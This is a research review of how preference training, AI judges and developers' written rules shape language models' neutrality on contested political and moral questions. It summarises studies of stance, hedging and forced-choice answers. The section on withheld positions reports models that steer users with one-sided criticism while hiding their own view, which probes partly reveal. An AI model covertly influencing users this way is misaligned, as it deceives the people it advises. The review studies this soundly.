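Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers proposed in 2022, turns written principles into training data. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* counts it among the leading techniques for encoding values in a model. Suppose the principle is to give balanced information on political questions, and a user asks whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. The model first drafts an answer, perhaps a flat yes. Developers then have the model criticise the draft against the principle and rewrite it, and the new version sets out the evidence on each side. They train the model to imitate many such rewrites.

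In the next stage, the model writes two answers to each new prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits the principle. Developers train a reward model on these choices, and optimisation then works as it does with human comparisons. The judge can pick the balanced answer even if every human rater would have preferred "yes". In the 2022 version, human raters still judged which answers were more helpful, while the AI judge assessed harmlessness.

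Anthropic now uses its constitution, which sets out its principles for Claude, at several stages of training, and Claude uses the document to produce synthetic training data. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company also uses it to rank responses. OpenAI intended the first draft of its rules, the *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), as guidelines for the researchers and labellers who create its preference data, while it worked on ways for models to learn from the document directly.

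Written rules and human raters can shape a model together. A human rater who follows a rule about balance passes it on to the model. InstructGPT's contractors, who were told to reward epistemic humility, may have done this. An AI judge has learned from human text, and often from human comparisons, so its verdicts may still reflect the averaged preferences of earlier raters.

### Neutral in answers, decisive in judgments

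In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested how AI judges handle questions that divide people. They assembled ten datasets of questions with two defensible answers, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste, unsolved scientific problems, social customs and political controversies. Where a dataset recorded human votes, they generally kept only questions where the more popular answer got at most 70%. For datasets without votes, they relied on sources such as the debate website procon.org. A language model wrote the 100 questions of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music.

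The researchers then put five models in different roles. When answering, a model could reason first and then agree, disagree or call the question debatable. When judging, it assessed one argument for each side, both written by another copy of the same model. In one version, it compared the two arguments directly and could declare a tie. In another, it scored each argument separately from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as neutral. For the debates, two copies argued over three rounds and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie. The table gives the share of neutral verdicts, averaged over the ten datasets.

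| Model | Answering | Comparing two arguments | Scoring arguments separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 6% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 11% | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 0.3% | 38% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 0.4% | 29% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 13% | 33% | 38% |

On the procon.org topics, GPT-4o called 94% of the questions debatable when it answered them, but as a judge it declared a tie in only 18% of its comparisons. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 90% and 1%. As judges, the models tended to choose "no" on scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary tract infections. They relied on constitutional precedent for the question of whether children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants should be citizens.

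Radharapu and colleagues conclude that current training may create only "a facade of neutrality", but their results are weaker evidence for this than the table suggests. A judge may prefer one argument because it is better written, so its choice does not always reveal a view on the question. The two Llama models almost never declared a tie on any dataset when they compared arguments. They may avoid ties whatever the question, and the benchmark had no settled questions for comparison. When Claude scored the arguments separately, it was as neutral on average as when it answered the questions. GPT-4o often picked a side when the prompt did not offer a neutral option, so the neutrality of the answers also depended on the wording.

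The drop still matters for training, because developers often collect AI preferences by having a judge compare two answers. If people split evenly on a question but the judge picks the same side every time, a reward model trained on the judge's labels gets only votes for that side. But the judges in this experiment compared only one-sided arguments. A judge that consistently prefers "yes" to "no" might still prefer a balanced answer over either one, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI judges reward or penalise hedging.

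### Predicting where people disagree

If AI judges could recognise cases that people disagree on, developers could send those cases to human raters. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compared AI judges with panels of five people who rated possible next turns in a conversation. They grouped the items by how many of the five people gave the most common rating, and measured how often an AI judge gave that rating too.

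| Agreement among the five raters | AI judge, five-point scale | AI judge, yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two agreed | 34% | 76% |
| Three or four agreed | 38% | 80% |
| All five agreed | 63% | 93% |

All five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Some of the decline is unavoidable, since the most common rating on a divided panel depends partly on which five people were chosen. The conversations were also mostly practical. Subasic and colleagues preferred questions like how to make a Caesar salad to questions like who makes the best one, so the raters were disagreeing about the quality of a reply rather than a contested claim.

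Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to predict disagreement among human raters. The models read an item and the raters' instructions, then estimated what share of the raters had chosen a given label. The items were chatbot comparisons from HelpSteer2 and online posts that people had labelled for hate speech or emotion.

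The researchers tested models tuned on human feedback, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 models, whose training rewards answers that pass automatic checks. The table covers strongly divided items, on which a third to a half of the raters held the minority view. It gives the average gap between the predicted and actual shares, in percentage points, for prompts without labelled examples.

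| Items | Human feedback, no reasoning | Human feedback, step-by-step reasoning | Automatically checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 27 | 20 | 24 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 21 | 22 |
| Positive emotion | 29 | 24 | 26 |
| Negative emotion | 28 | 22 | 26 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22 | 19 | 25 |

On every kind of item, step-by-step reasoning helped the models tuned on human feedback. The R1 models did worse than these reasoning models throughout, but on four of the five rows they beat the models that did not reason. That advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt included labelled examples. Making the R1 models think for longer rarely helped.

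On average, every model in the table did worse than a program that always answered "half", which would be off by at most 17 points on these items. On a random sample of chatbot comparisons, including many that raters agreed about, the best large model's predictions of disagreement had a correlation of only 0.23 with actual disagreement. An AI judge would therefore be a poor guide to which comparisons need a second human opinion.

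Ni and colleagues read 40 items on which the largest R1 model and its counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, made different predictions. In 85% of these cases, R1's responses focused on the labelling instructions, on the assumption that everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's took into account how people's backgrounds might affect their choices. They suggest that training on problems with one right answer encourages R1's approach. However, the smaller R1 models were trained to imitate the largest one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of automatic checks.

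A model can be well calibrated even if it predicts disagreement poorly. Suppose 60% of people choose a label and the model is certain that most people chose that label. Its certainty is justified, but it doesn't show that 40% of people chose something else.

### Rewarding a model for its own moral arguments

An AI judge's preferences can make a model more categorical without any new human votes. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind trained a small language model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about moral dilemmas and had the same model judge its arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels. A logic program confirmed that each dilemma, as they had encoded it, involved two duties that no action could fulfil together, which ruled out easy compromises.

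For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical viewpoint, such as utilitarianism. It then judged every pair of arguments twice, reversing their order the second time. An argument won only if the model preferred it both times. Otherwise, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers converted the wins and ties into scores, subtracted a penalty for length, and trained the model to produce more arguments like the high-scoring ones.

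The reward therefore favoured arguments that won regardless of their position, but it included no check on whether their conclusions were right. During training, the model used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less. On everyday advice questions, the share of indirect, hedged replies fell from 26% to 6%. On ambiguous moral dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 7% of cases, down from 14%. The model still identified moral conflict, and it identified ambiguity slightly more often than before.

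The model's judgment did not improve in other respects. In a test that presented the same conflict from each person's point of view, it sided with whoever was telling the story 44% of the time, compared with 45% before training. It accepted the user's framing of a problem in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. Its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

Suppose two flatmates quarrel over a broken promise, and each asks the model who is to blame. If the model always blames the absent flatmate, it gives them contradictory verdicts. It still passes the consistency test, as would a model with a fixed prejudice, because reversing the order of the options in either conversation doesn't change the verdict.

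De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts adopts the user's premise because it is the easiest one available. They did not test this explanation directly, but another result fits it. When they put four chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt, reversing the options changed its verdict in only 2% of cases, but it accepted the user's framing in 29%.

The experiment used one small model and trained it once in each condition. The model also graded its own replies for hedging and framing, although a larger judge from the same family found changes in the same direction. There was no comparison run with a separate judge or human votes, so it is unclear whether judging its own arguments made the model categorical. Still, the model learned to hedge less from rewards that contained no human votes, so changes in hedging need not come from human raters.

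### What developers' rules ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that call for neutrality on contested questions. By February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec had a section headed "Assume an objective point of view". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi lists this section alongside rules against lying and sycophancy. OpenAI said models should give thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda".

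In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. A user can ask for a one-sided essay on the minimum wage, but the model should not shift towards the user's politics unless asked. OpenAI updated the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026 and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

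Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write in *Claude's Constitution* (21 January 2026) that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". They want Claude to "err on the side of providing balanced information on political questions" (quoted in learntechmaury, *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*) because, they write, people across the political spectrum should rightly see it as fair and trustworthy. This reason for neutrality applies even to questions where the evidence favours one side, and it does not depend on how raters voted.

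Both companies also want their models to state facts accurately, which limits how far neutrality should go. According to AINews's summary, Anthropic's November 2025 list of ideal behaviours includes factual accuracy and calls for multiple perspectives "where consensus is lacking". Under that rule, a model should present both sides of the minimum wage debate, but doing the same for whether smoking causes lung cancer would be false balance. OpenAI's rule on truthfulness should have a similar effect, because a model misleads the user if it presents a false premise as one of two reasonable views.

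Someone still has to decide which questions are settled and which facts an answer should include. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* calls it naive or disingenuous to imply that "important context" can be separated from controversy. A rule that calls for objectivity moves these decisions from raters to the people who write the rule and the model that applies it.

Developers can also add rules after training. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic rewrote Claude's system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, to discourage unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric. Anthropic also asked Claude to use neutral terms and to describe opposing views well enough to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", meaning that people who hold those views would accept the descriptions as their own. Two users of the same trained model could therefore see different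 degrees of neutrality if only one of them uses it with the system prompt.

Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the Model Spec, accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, or generalise in unintended ways. In March 2026 the company released a set of test scenarios covering as many of the document's rules as possible. Newer models complied more often, though OpenAI notes that this is partly because older models were tested against rules written after their release.

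### How the companies test for even-handedness

Anthropic's November 2025 test measured whether models treat matching requests from opposite political sides alike. Fortune gives the scores as 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced these. All five companies face a divided public, so human disagreement alone can't explain such a wide spread. It could reflect differences in raters, rules or other parts of training.

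A model can be even-handed without being accurate. For example, it could write equally persuasive essays for and against a false claim. A high score for even-handedness is good evidence that a model follows a rule of equal treatment, but it shows little about how the model weighs evidence.

OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, looks for somewhat different faults. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, these include expressing personal political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language and presenting only one side of a contested topic. The article's criticism is that OpenAI never defines "bias" and that the test is more about how the model talks than whether its claims are accurate. If so, a model could improve its score by learning to sound impartial. OpenAI's test, like Anthropic's, measures how well a model follows its developer's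 idea of neutrality.

### Separating a rule from an average

A model could give a neutral answer about the minimum wage because raters liked a balanced answer second best, or because an AI judge applied a written principle favoring such answers. If averaging causes the neutrality, it should increase where raters are more divided and change when developers recruit a different group. If a rule causes it, neutrality should appear on the topics the rule covers, even where the raters all agree, and change when developers revise the rule.

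Removing the system prompt is the easiest test, because it leaves the trained model unchanged. If the neutrality disappears, the prompt was producing it. Otherwise, it could still come from a principle used during training rather than from averaging the raters' judgments. To tell which, a developer would have to train two copies of a model on the same human comparisons, include the principle for only one of them, and ask both the same contested questions.

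## How models' stances change between pretraining and release

Several research groups have asked models the same political questions before and after tuning. They agree that tuning makes the answers more uniform, but some found that it made models neutral and others found that it made them consistently partisan. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers asked the questions.

### A narrower spread of survey answers

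In an early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability that each model gave to each option with the share of poll respondents who chose it.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which the company had tuned with human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. People's answers were far more divided, even within one political party. When the researchers exaggerated each political group's answers until its most common view dominated, the model's answers came close to the exaggerated ones for liberals and moderates. For example, its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time.

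This looks like preference collapse, in which optimisation turns a lead among raters into near-unanimity. It also fits the weak sense of consensus deference, in which a model states a majority's view as plain fact. But we can't tell from the study whose majority it was. OpenAI's tuned models agreed most with liberal, well-educated and high-income people, which roughly matches the contractors described in the InstructGPT paper. However, OpenAI had not published who rated answers for its commercial models. AI21's tuned model behaved much like the untuned ones, so tuning on human feedback doesn't always have this effect.

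The tuned models rarely declined to answer, with refusal rates as low as 1–2%. Santurkar and colleagues warned that multiple-choice answers might not predict what a model writes in conversation, and later work supports their concern.

### Neutral text and partisan structure

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, with its tuned version. Both versions freely continued 84 sentence openings, such as "Abortion access in America should be".

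The untuned model usually continued the prompts in a partisan voice, though the side varied. It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege", and that Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, would be a disaster. It completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as though the foundation were speaking. The tuned model called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" and listed arguments for and against. It described the Heritage Foundation as an outside observer would. Tam reports that the tuned model answered all 84 prompts neutrally.

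Some of the prompts concerned settled science, such as evolution by natural selection. Giving both sides equal weight on those prompts would be false balance, but Tam measured partisanship, not accuracy. The steak recipe also changed slightly. The untuned model said the best way to cook a steak was to sear it and finish it in the oven, while the tuned one first said it was a matter of personal preference. That hedge is reasonable for a question of taste, but it also suggests that the habit of hedging extends beyond politics.

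Tam also looked for partisanship inside the model, using a method that works as follows.

1. Feed the tuned model 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and record its activations partway through, at layer 18 of 32.
2. Fit a simple classifier that predicts each author's party from those activations. A randomly chosen Republican tweet outscores a randomly chosen Democratic one about 93.5% of the time.
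3. Treat the classifier's weights as a direction in the space of activations. How far a new prompt's activations lie along that direction is its partisan score, with positive numbers on the Republican side.

Across the 84 prompts, the untuned model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the tuned model's from −0.01 to 0.39. The standard deviation fell from 0.235 to 0.07.

Tam argues that tuning left the partisan structure in the model but disconnected it from the model's writing. The best evidence is that the classifier works so well on the tuned model, which must therefore still represent the difference between the parties. Tam also cites earlier experiments in which amplifying the whole direction made the tuned model reverse its stance and invent political authorities, although the change was sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

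Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of separate features, and identified five linked to political content, including progressive advocacy and attacks on Biden. All five were active on some prompts in the untuned model and on none in the tuned one. Tam then added individual features to the activations while each model generated text. Adding the anti-Biden feature led the untuned model to call federal diversity programmes "a joke", but the tuned model still described them neutrally. The partisan scores of both models rose by the same amount, which Tam takes as a sign that the tuned model's representations still respond. The equal rise is weak evidence for this, because adding a fixed quantity to the activations would raise the score by the same amount in any model.

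The fall in range is also less clear than it looks. Tam trained the classifier only on the tuned model and acknowledges that the untuned model's scores therefore can't be read as degrees of partisanship. The tuned model's activations were also more alike in general, with 244 distinct features across the prompts, compared with 706 for the untuned model. One feature, which seemed to represent a formal style with numbered points, contributed most to the tuned model's score on 83 of the 84 prompts. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from a uniform writing style.

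The study covers one small model and doesn't show which part of tuning produced the neutrality. Meta combined imitation of good answers with DPO over several rounds, and Tam compared the model only before and after tuning.

### Neutral answers in three model families

For a broader comparison, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, collected 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries and asked models for their stance on each post. They worded the question five ways, each time offering the options support, oppose, neutral and not sure. The table shows the results before and after tuning for three model families, including how far each model's answers agreed across the five wordings.

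| Model | Neutral answers | Agreement across wordings | Agreement without "neutral" and "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% to 22.1% | 60.8% to 49.5% | 67.8% to 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% to 11.4% | 56.9% to 61.7% | 70.1% to 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% to 16.2% | 56.5% to 54.2% | 63.0% to 70.3% |

Neutral answers became more common in all three families. The last two columns suggest that this neutrality depends on the wording. Tuned Gemma's answers were less consistent across wordings than the untuned version's, but this difference disappeared when the researchers excluded neutral and unsure answers. Rewording seems to have changed its answers between neutral and taking a side more often than from one side to the other.

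Osman and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the rise may reflect developers' efforts to make models politically neutral. Written rules could produce the same rise even if no votes were averaged.

Tam found tuned Llama 3.1 8B neutral on every prompt, but here the same model chose "neutral" only 11.4% of the time. That option was always available, so a lack of choices can't explain the difference. A model may be more likely to take a side when asked for its own stance than when given a sentence to finish. The material also differed, and it is easier to endorse a politician's call for peace than to take a side on abortion.

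### From a mixed centre to a consistent side

When models can't give a neutral answer, tuning seems to have the opposite effect. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer policy questions from a large US election survey with one word, "Support" or "Oppose". They tested Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B before and after tuning, and placed each on the same left–right scale as the survey's respondents.

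The untuned models mostly scored within a point of people who favoured neither party. After tuning, all three moved left by 1.0 to 3.4 points and ended near the average strong Democrat. In the 2022 survey they scored about −2.75, compared with −3.06 for strong Democrats.

The untuned models scored near the centre because they gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, not because their opinions were moderate. Their answers were at least as inconsistent as the median voter's. The researchers measured inconsistency by scoring each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1 and taking the variance. A model that answers half the questions each way has a variance of 1, the maximum. The tuned versions' variance fell to about 0.6, the level of strong partisans, which corresponds to giving roughly 80% of answers on one side.

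A model that can't do the task can also score near the centre. Untuned Mistral Nemo chose "Support" on every question when that word came first and "Oppose" on every question when "Oppose" came first, so the researchers excluded it. The other three models gave the same answer in both orders at least 85% of the time, so their mixed answers are unlikely to be only noise.

The result is hard to explain as models repeating the majority view of Americans. In a larger set of 43 models, about half of the positions on individual issues were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only a minority of voters are that far left. The models could still be repeating the majority view of their raters, whose opinions nobody outside the companies knows. But a political lean is weak evidence of that, because reward models can develop one even when their training data has almost no political content.

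### How the format produces both results

A tuned model asked an open question about raising the minimum wage might set out the case for each side. If a survey allows only a one-word answer, the model can't present both sides, so any slight lean decides its response. Aldahoul and colleagues ran each version of a model ten times and recorded its most common answer, so a model that chose "Support" six times out of ten scored the same as one that chose it every time. A weak lean repeated across dozens of questions can therefore look like firm partisanship.

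Tam explains the left lean found in many studies in a similar way, suggesting that it may be an artefact of the format. That goes too far, because users do ask for one-word verdicts, and a model that leans the same way each time will influence them or any system that relies on its choices. AI judges show the same pattern when they call a question debatable in their own answers but pick a winner between two arguments.

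A model's answers also depend on how the survey is framed. Aldahoul and colleagues usually told models to pretend to be a US voter. Dropping that instruction changed the answers only moderately, but when they asked for a reply "as an LLM", several models refused to take a position on many questions. These models' neutrality seems to come partly from the assistant role.

Neither format tests relativism, because a model can list perspectives without indicating whether one of them is right, and a forced choice gives it no way to indicate this.

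### Which stage of training sets the stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' stances changed during tuning, instead of only comparing them before and after. They saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout training and gave each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

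Most of the change in stance came from imitating example answers, before any preference training. WildChat, one set of examples, contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chatbot, and about 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. A small Llama model trained on WildChat became 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral about immigration, and nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained instead on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset whose answers mostly take a supportive stance, it became 15 points more supportive and hardly more neutral.

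Preference training then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues applied three methods, including DPO, to two popular datasets. For one of them, UltraFeedback, they report that neutrality on abortion, immigration and climate change fell under every method, by 5 to 24 points. They consider these changes small, but the drops are evidence against the idea that preference training generally adds neutrality. They are limited evidence about averaging human votes, because AI supplied UltraFeedback's preferences.

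The chosen and rejected answers in these datasets differed mostly in style and hardly in stance, which would explain the small effect. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had a model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they labelled the supportive answers as preferred, DPO made the small Llama model 53 points more supportive on immigration. Reversing the labels moved it only partway towards opposition. A method with a separate reward model and a strong penalty for drifting from the starting point barely moved the model either way.

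Comparisons can therefore change a model's stance if the answers differ in stance and the penalty allows it. But every pair here had one answer from each side, neither of them hedged, and every label favored the same side, so there were no conflicting judgments to average.

These results suggest that a model can acquire neutrality by copying another model. GPT-3.5, the model copied here, had its own tuning, and its neutral answers may have come from averaged votes, written rules or both.

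### A controlled test of merging rules

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether the merging itself matters. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers to prompts about gender. They used a five-point scale for qualities such as emotional awareness and toxicity (rude, threatening or disrespectful language). About three people rated each of 1,761 answers, and they gave different ratings about 85% of the time.

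The researchers used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on versions of these ratings. All seven were "uncensored" models, which had already had some tuning but readily produced offensive text. GPT-4o mini then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. Two human experts checked 50 of its scores and agreed with 85% of them.

Changing the raters had small effects. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, which fits with women having rated the same answers as more toxic. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. Members of each group disagreed among themselves, so these averages don't describe a shared view.

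Toxicity fell slightly more when the rating scale had more points, by 0.242 with the full five-point ratings, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. The choice of merging rule had the largest effect.

| Rule | What the models learned from | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | Every rater's judgment separately | −0.242 |
| Average | The mean rating, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
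| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Random choice | One rater's judgment | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only the answers that all raters scored alike | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses it. The table only partly supports this, because the rules also produced different amounts of data. Keeping every rating gave about 5,500 judgments of toxicity, while requiring full consensus would have left only about 260 answers. Choosing one rater at random preserves, on average, the same split of opinion as keeping everyone, but it did much worse, most likely because it used about a third as many ratings.

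Averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping them all, although it removes the disagreement from each item. It may simply have made the labels less noisy. Majority voting did little better than random choice, perhaps because three people using a five-point scale often give three different ratings, and the rule then picks one at random. The experiment shows that the rule for merging ratings can change a trained model's behaviour even when the raters and the answers stay the same.

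Toxicity scores don't measure epistemic stance, however. "Yes, it costs jobs", "No, it doesn't" and "Economists disagree" could all score zero. Ali and colleagues did not measure hedging, neutrality or accuracy on contested questions, so their results don't show whether any of the five rules makes a model more likely to answer "Economists disagree".

### The missing experiment

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same comparisons by the same raters, changing only the rule for merging the raters' judgments, and then measure each copy's stance. The starting model should have learned to answer questions by training on examples that don't favour neutrality, and the training in the test shouldn't use written principles or AI judges. For each prompt, five raters would compare an assertion, a denial and a hedge of similar length.

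The copies would differ as follows, with equal weight for each comparison so that no copy gets more data.

| Copy | Training labels for a comparison that splits 3–2 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Three votes for one answer and two for the other | Keeps the split |
| Majority | Five votes for the winner | Removes the split |
| Random | Five copies of one randomly chosen vote | Shows how much results vary by chance |
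| Single camp | Votes only from raters who share a view | Shows whether hedging needs disagreement |

The majority copy could hedge more or assert more than the pooled copy, depending on which answer leads among the raters. In the earlier example of two equal camps with noisy votes, the hedge has a modest lead. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, a fully trained pooled copy would hedge in 44% of its answers and a majority copy in 54%. At β = 0.1, the figures would be 98% and nearly 100%, a difference that would be very hard to detect. Researchers should therefore include a setting with weak optimisation, and repeat each run several times to separate the effect of the rule from chance.

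They would then test each copy on new questions of all four kinds, both in free text and with fixed options.

| Kind of question | Example | Sign that the merging rule affects stance |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Does smoking cause lung cancer? | One copy adds more needless caveats than another |
| Open empirical question | Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs? | Stated confidence follows the raters' split instead of the evidence |
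| Ambiguous question | When did Malaysia become independent? | One copy gives only the majority's date while another gives both |
| Question of value | Is the death penalty just? | One copy gives the majority's verdict while another reports several views |

Researchers could add the earlier tests for relativism and strong consensus deference, which use a follow-up question and a prompt that describes a different majority. Testing saved copies throughout training, as Bhatia and colleagues did, would also show when any difference appears.

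If the pooled and majority copies hedged equally often, and both hedged more than the starting model, preference training would be adding caveats under either rule. If the single-camp copies hedged just as much, the cause would be the raters' shared preference for caveats rather than their disagreement.

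## How released models answer contested and settled questions

Until someone runs an experiment that varies only the rule for merging raters' judgments, the behaviour of released models is the main evidence. It is indirect, because a model's answers reflect its whole training and its developer's rules as well as any averaging. It is also easy to misread. If a model replies "Economists disagree" when a user asks whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, it may have no stance, it may be withholding one, or it may have one that it gives up as soon as the user argues against it. The reply may also express relativism.

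Researchers often try to get past a model's neutral reply by allowing it to answer only "yes" or "no". A single "yes" fits all four possibilities, so they need further tests.

| What lies behind "Economists disagree" | Answer under a forced choice | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No stance | Varies between repeats or with the order of the options | Repeat the forced choice many times |
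| A stance the model withholds | Stays the same | Compare the choice with the advice the model gives freely |
| A stance that yields to pressure | Stays the same while nobody argues | Have different users argue for each side |
| The view that neither side is correct | Hard to predict, since neither option expresses it | Ask whether one side could be right whatever people think |

A model's answer to an open question also depends on how the question is worded. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* put 104 items to eight models in five ways, including a request for expert opinion and a request for the model's own position. Asked neutrally whether expertise improves policy decisions, the model GLM-5 gave a balanced account. It argued for a position when the prompt invited one, and it disagreed with a user who called the matter clear-cut. A study that used only one of these prompts would have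 classed GLM-5 as either neutral or opinionated, depending on the prompt.

### Positions that models withhold

The most detailed comparison of forced choices with ordinary advice comes from Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?* They put 220 questions with no agreed answer to six models. The questions covered public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software engineering and how far people should trust AI. Each question had two opposing answers, and the researchers used it in four ways:

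- **Forced choice:** the model had to pick an answer. The researchers treated its usual pick over six attempts as its position.
- **Advocacy:** the model had to make the best case for one of the answers.
- **Hypothetical:** a user described the question as one that someone had asked them, and leaned towards an answer.
- **Advice:** the user faced the decision personally, and again leaned towards an answer.

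Two AI judges scored each reply from −4 to +4 according to which answer it supported, and the researchers set the signs so that positive scores favoured the model's own pick. They then compared how the model replied to users who leaned in opposite directions. For example, a model might pick "yes" on the minimum wage, then score +3 with a user who leaned towards "yes" and +1 with a user who leaned towards "no". The average, 2, measures the influence of the model's own position, and half the difference, 1, measures the user's influence. A model that scored +4 and −4 would simply be following the user, and one that scored 0 both times would be endorsing neither side.

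In the advocacy test, all six models argued for either side at nearly full strength. They differed when a user wanted help thinking through a policy question. Ministral 14B, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Terra mostly followed the user, while Grok 4.6 pushed its own position more. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of their policy replies, and each of the other four did so in at most a quarter of theirs.

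Sonnet and Muse look equally neutral by that measure, but they differed in the forced choice. Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. Yet Muse stated no view of its own in any of its 282 scored policy replies. Muse's replies therefore left out strong positions that it took in the forced choice, while Sonnet had few to leave out. Pradhan and colleagues don't treat a forced choice as a belief, so this comparison shows only that the two formats gave different results. The AI judges in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* showed a similar gap between roles.

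The models pushed their own positions more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on public policy. This fits poorly with the idea that human disagreement generally teaches models to hedge, because the dilemmas had no obvious answer. Pradhan and colleagues adapted them from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 28 earlier models. Most of those models chose the commonsense action in clear cases, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and expressed uncertainty in ambiguous ones, such as telling a white lie. The two studies' methods differ too much to show whether models have become more opinionated.

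A model's position can also shape advice that never mentions it. In the hypothetical conversations, 46% of replies one-sidedly criticised the user's side when the user leaned against the model's pick, compared with 16% when the user leaned towards it. The models did not disclose a view of their own in 85% of the critical replies. Sonnet disclosed its view in 42% of its critical replies, and Grok did so in 1%.

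Pradhan and colleagues also looked for each model's own position in the activations of the three open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. Ministral followed users' political leanings almost completely, yet a simple classifier could identify its own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. Pushing the activations away from each model's own side reversed the advice of two of the three models, while an equally strong push in a random direction did not. The classifier may partly detect a general assistant persona, and the study used only one English template for each framing. Still, the results suggest that a neutral or agreeable reply is not good evidence that a model has no position.

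### Default positions and refusals

Other studies cover more issues in less depth. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested nine models on 107 issues from ProCon, a debate website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. The models had to choose a side, first with no arguments in the prompt and then with arguments from the site. Without arguments, models chose the same side at least 95% of the time in 222 (38.6%) of 575 model-issue pairs. Every model that took the full test was this consistent on 21 of the issues, including employer vaccine mandates and whether golf is a sport.

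Claude Opus 4 often refused to choose, with refusal rates of 38% on legal abortion, 69% on sanctuary cities (US cities that limit cooperation with immigration authorities) and 83% on gun control. Adding arguments to the prompt sharply reduced the refusals, even when the arguments were balanced.

The arguments changed the task. A model can judge which of the supplied arguments is stronger without having had a view beforehand, so they may not have revealed a position Claude had been withholding. For the same reason, a model that changes sides after reading good arguments is not necessarily deferring to anyone.

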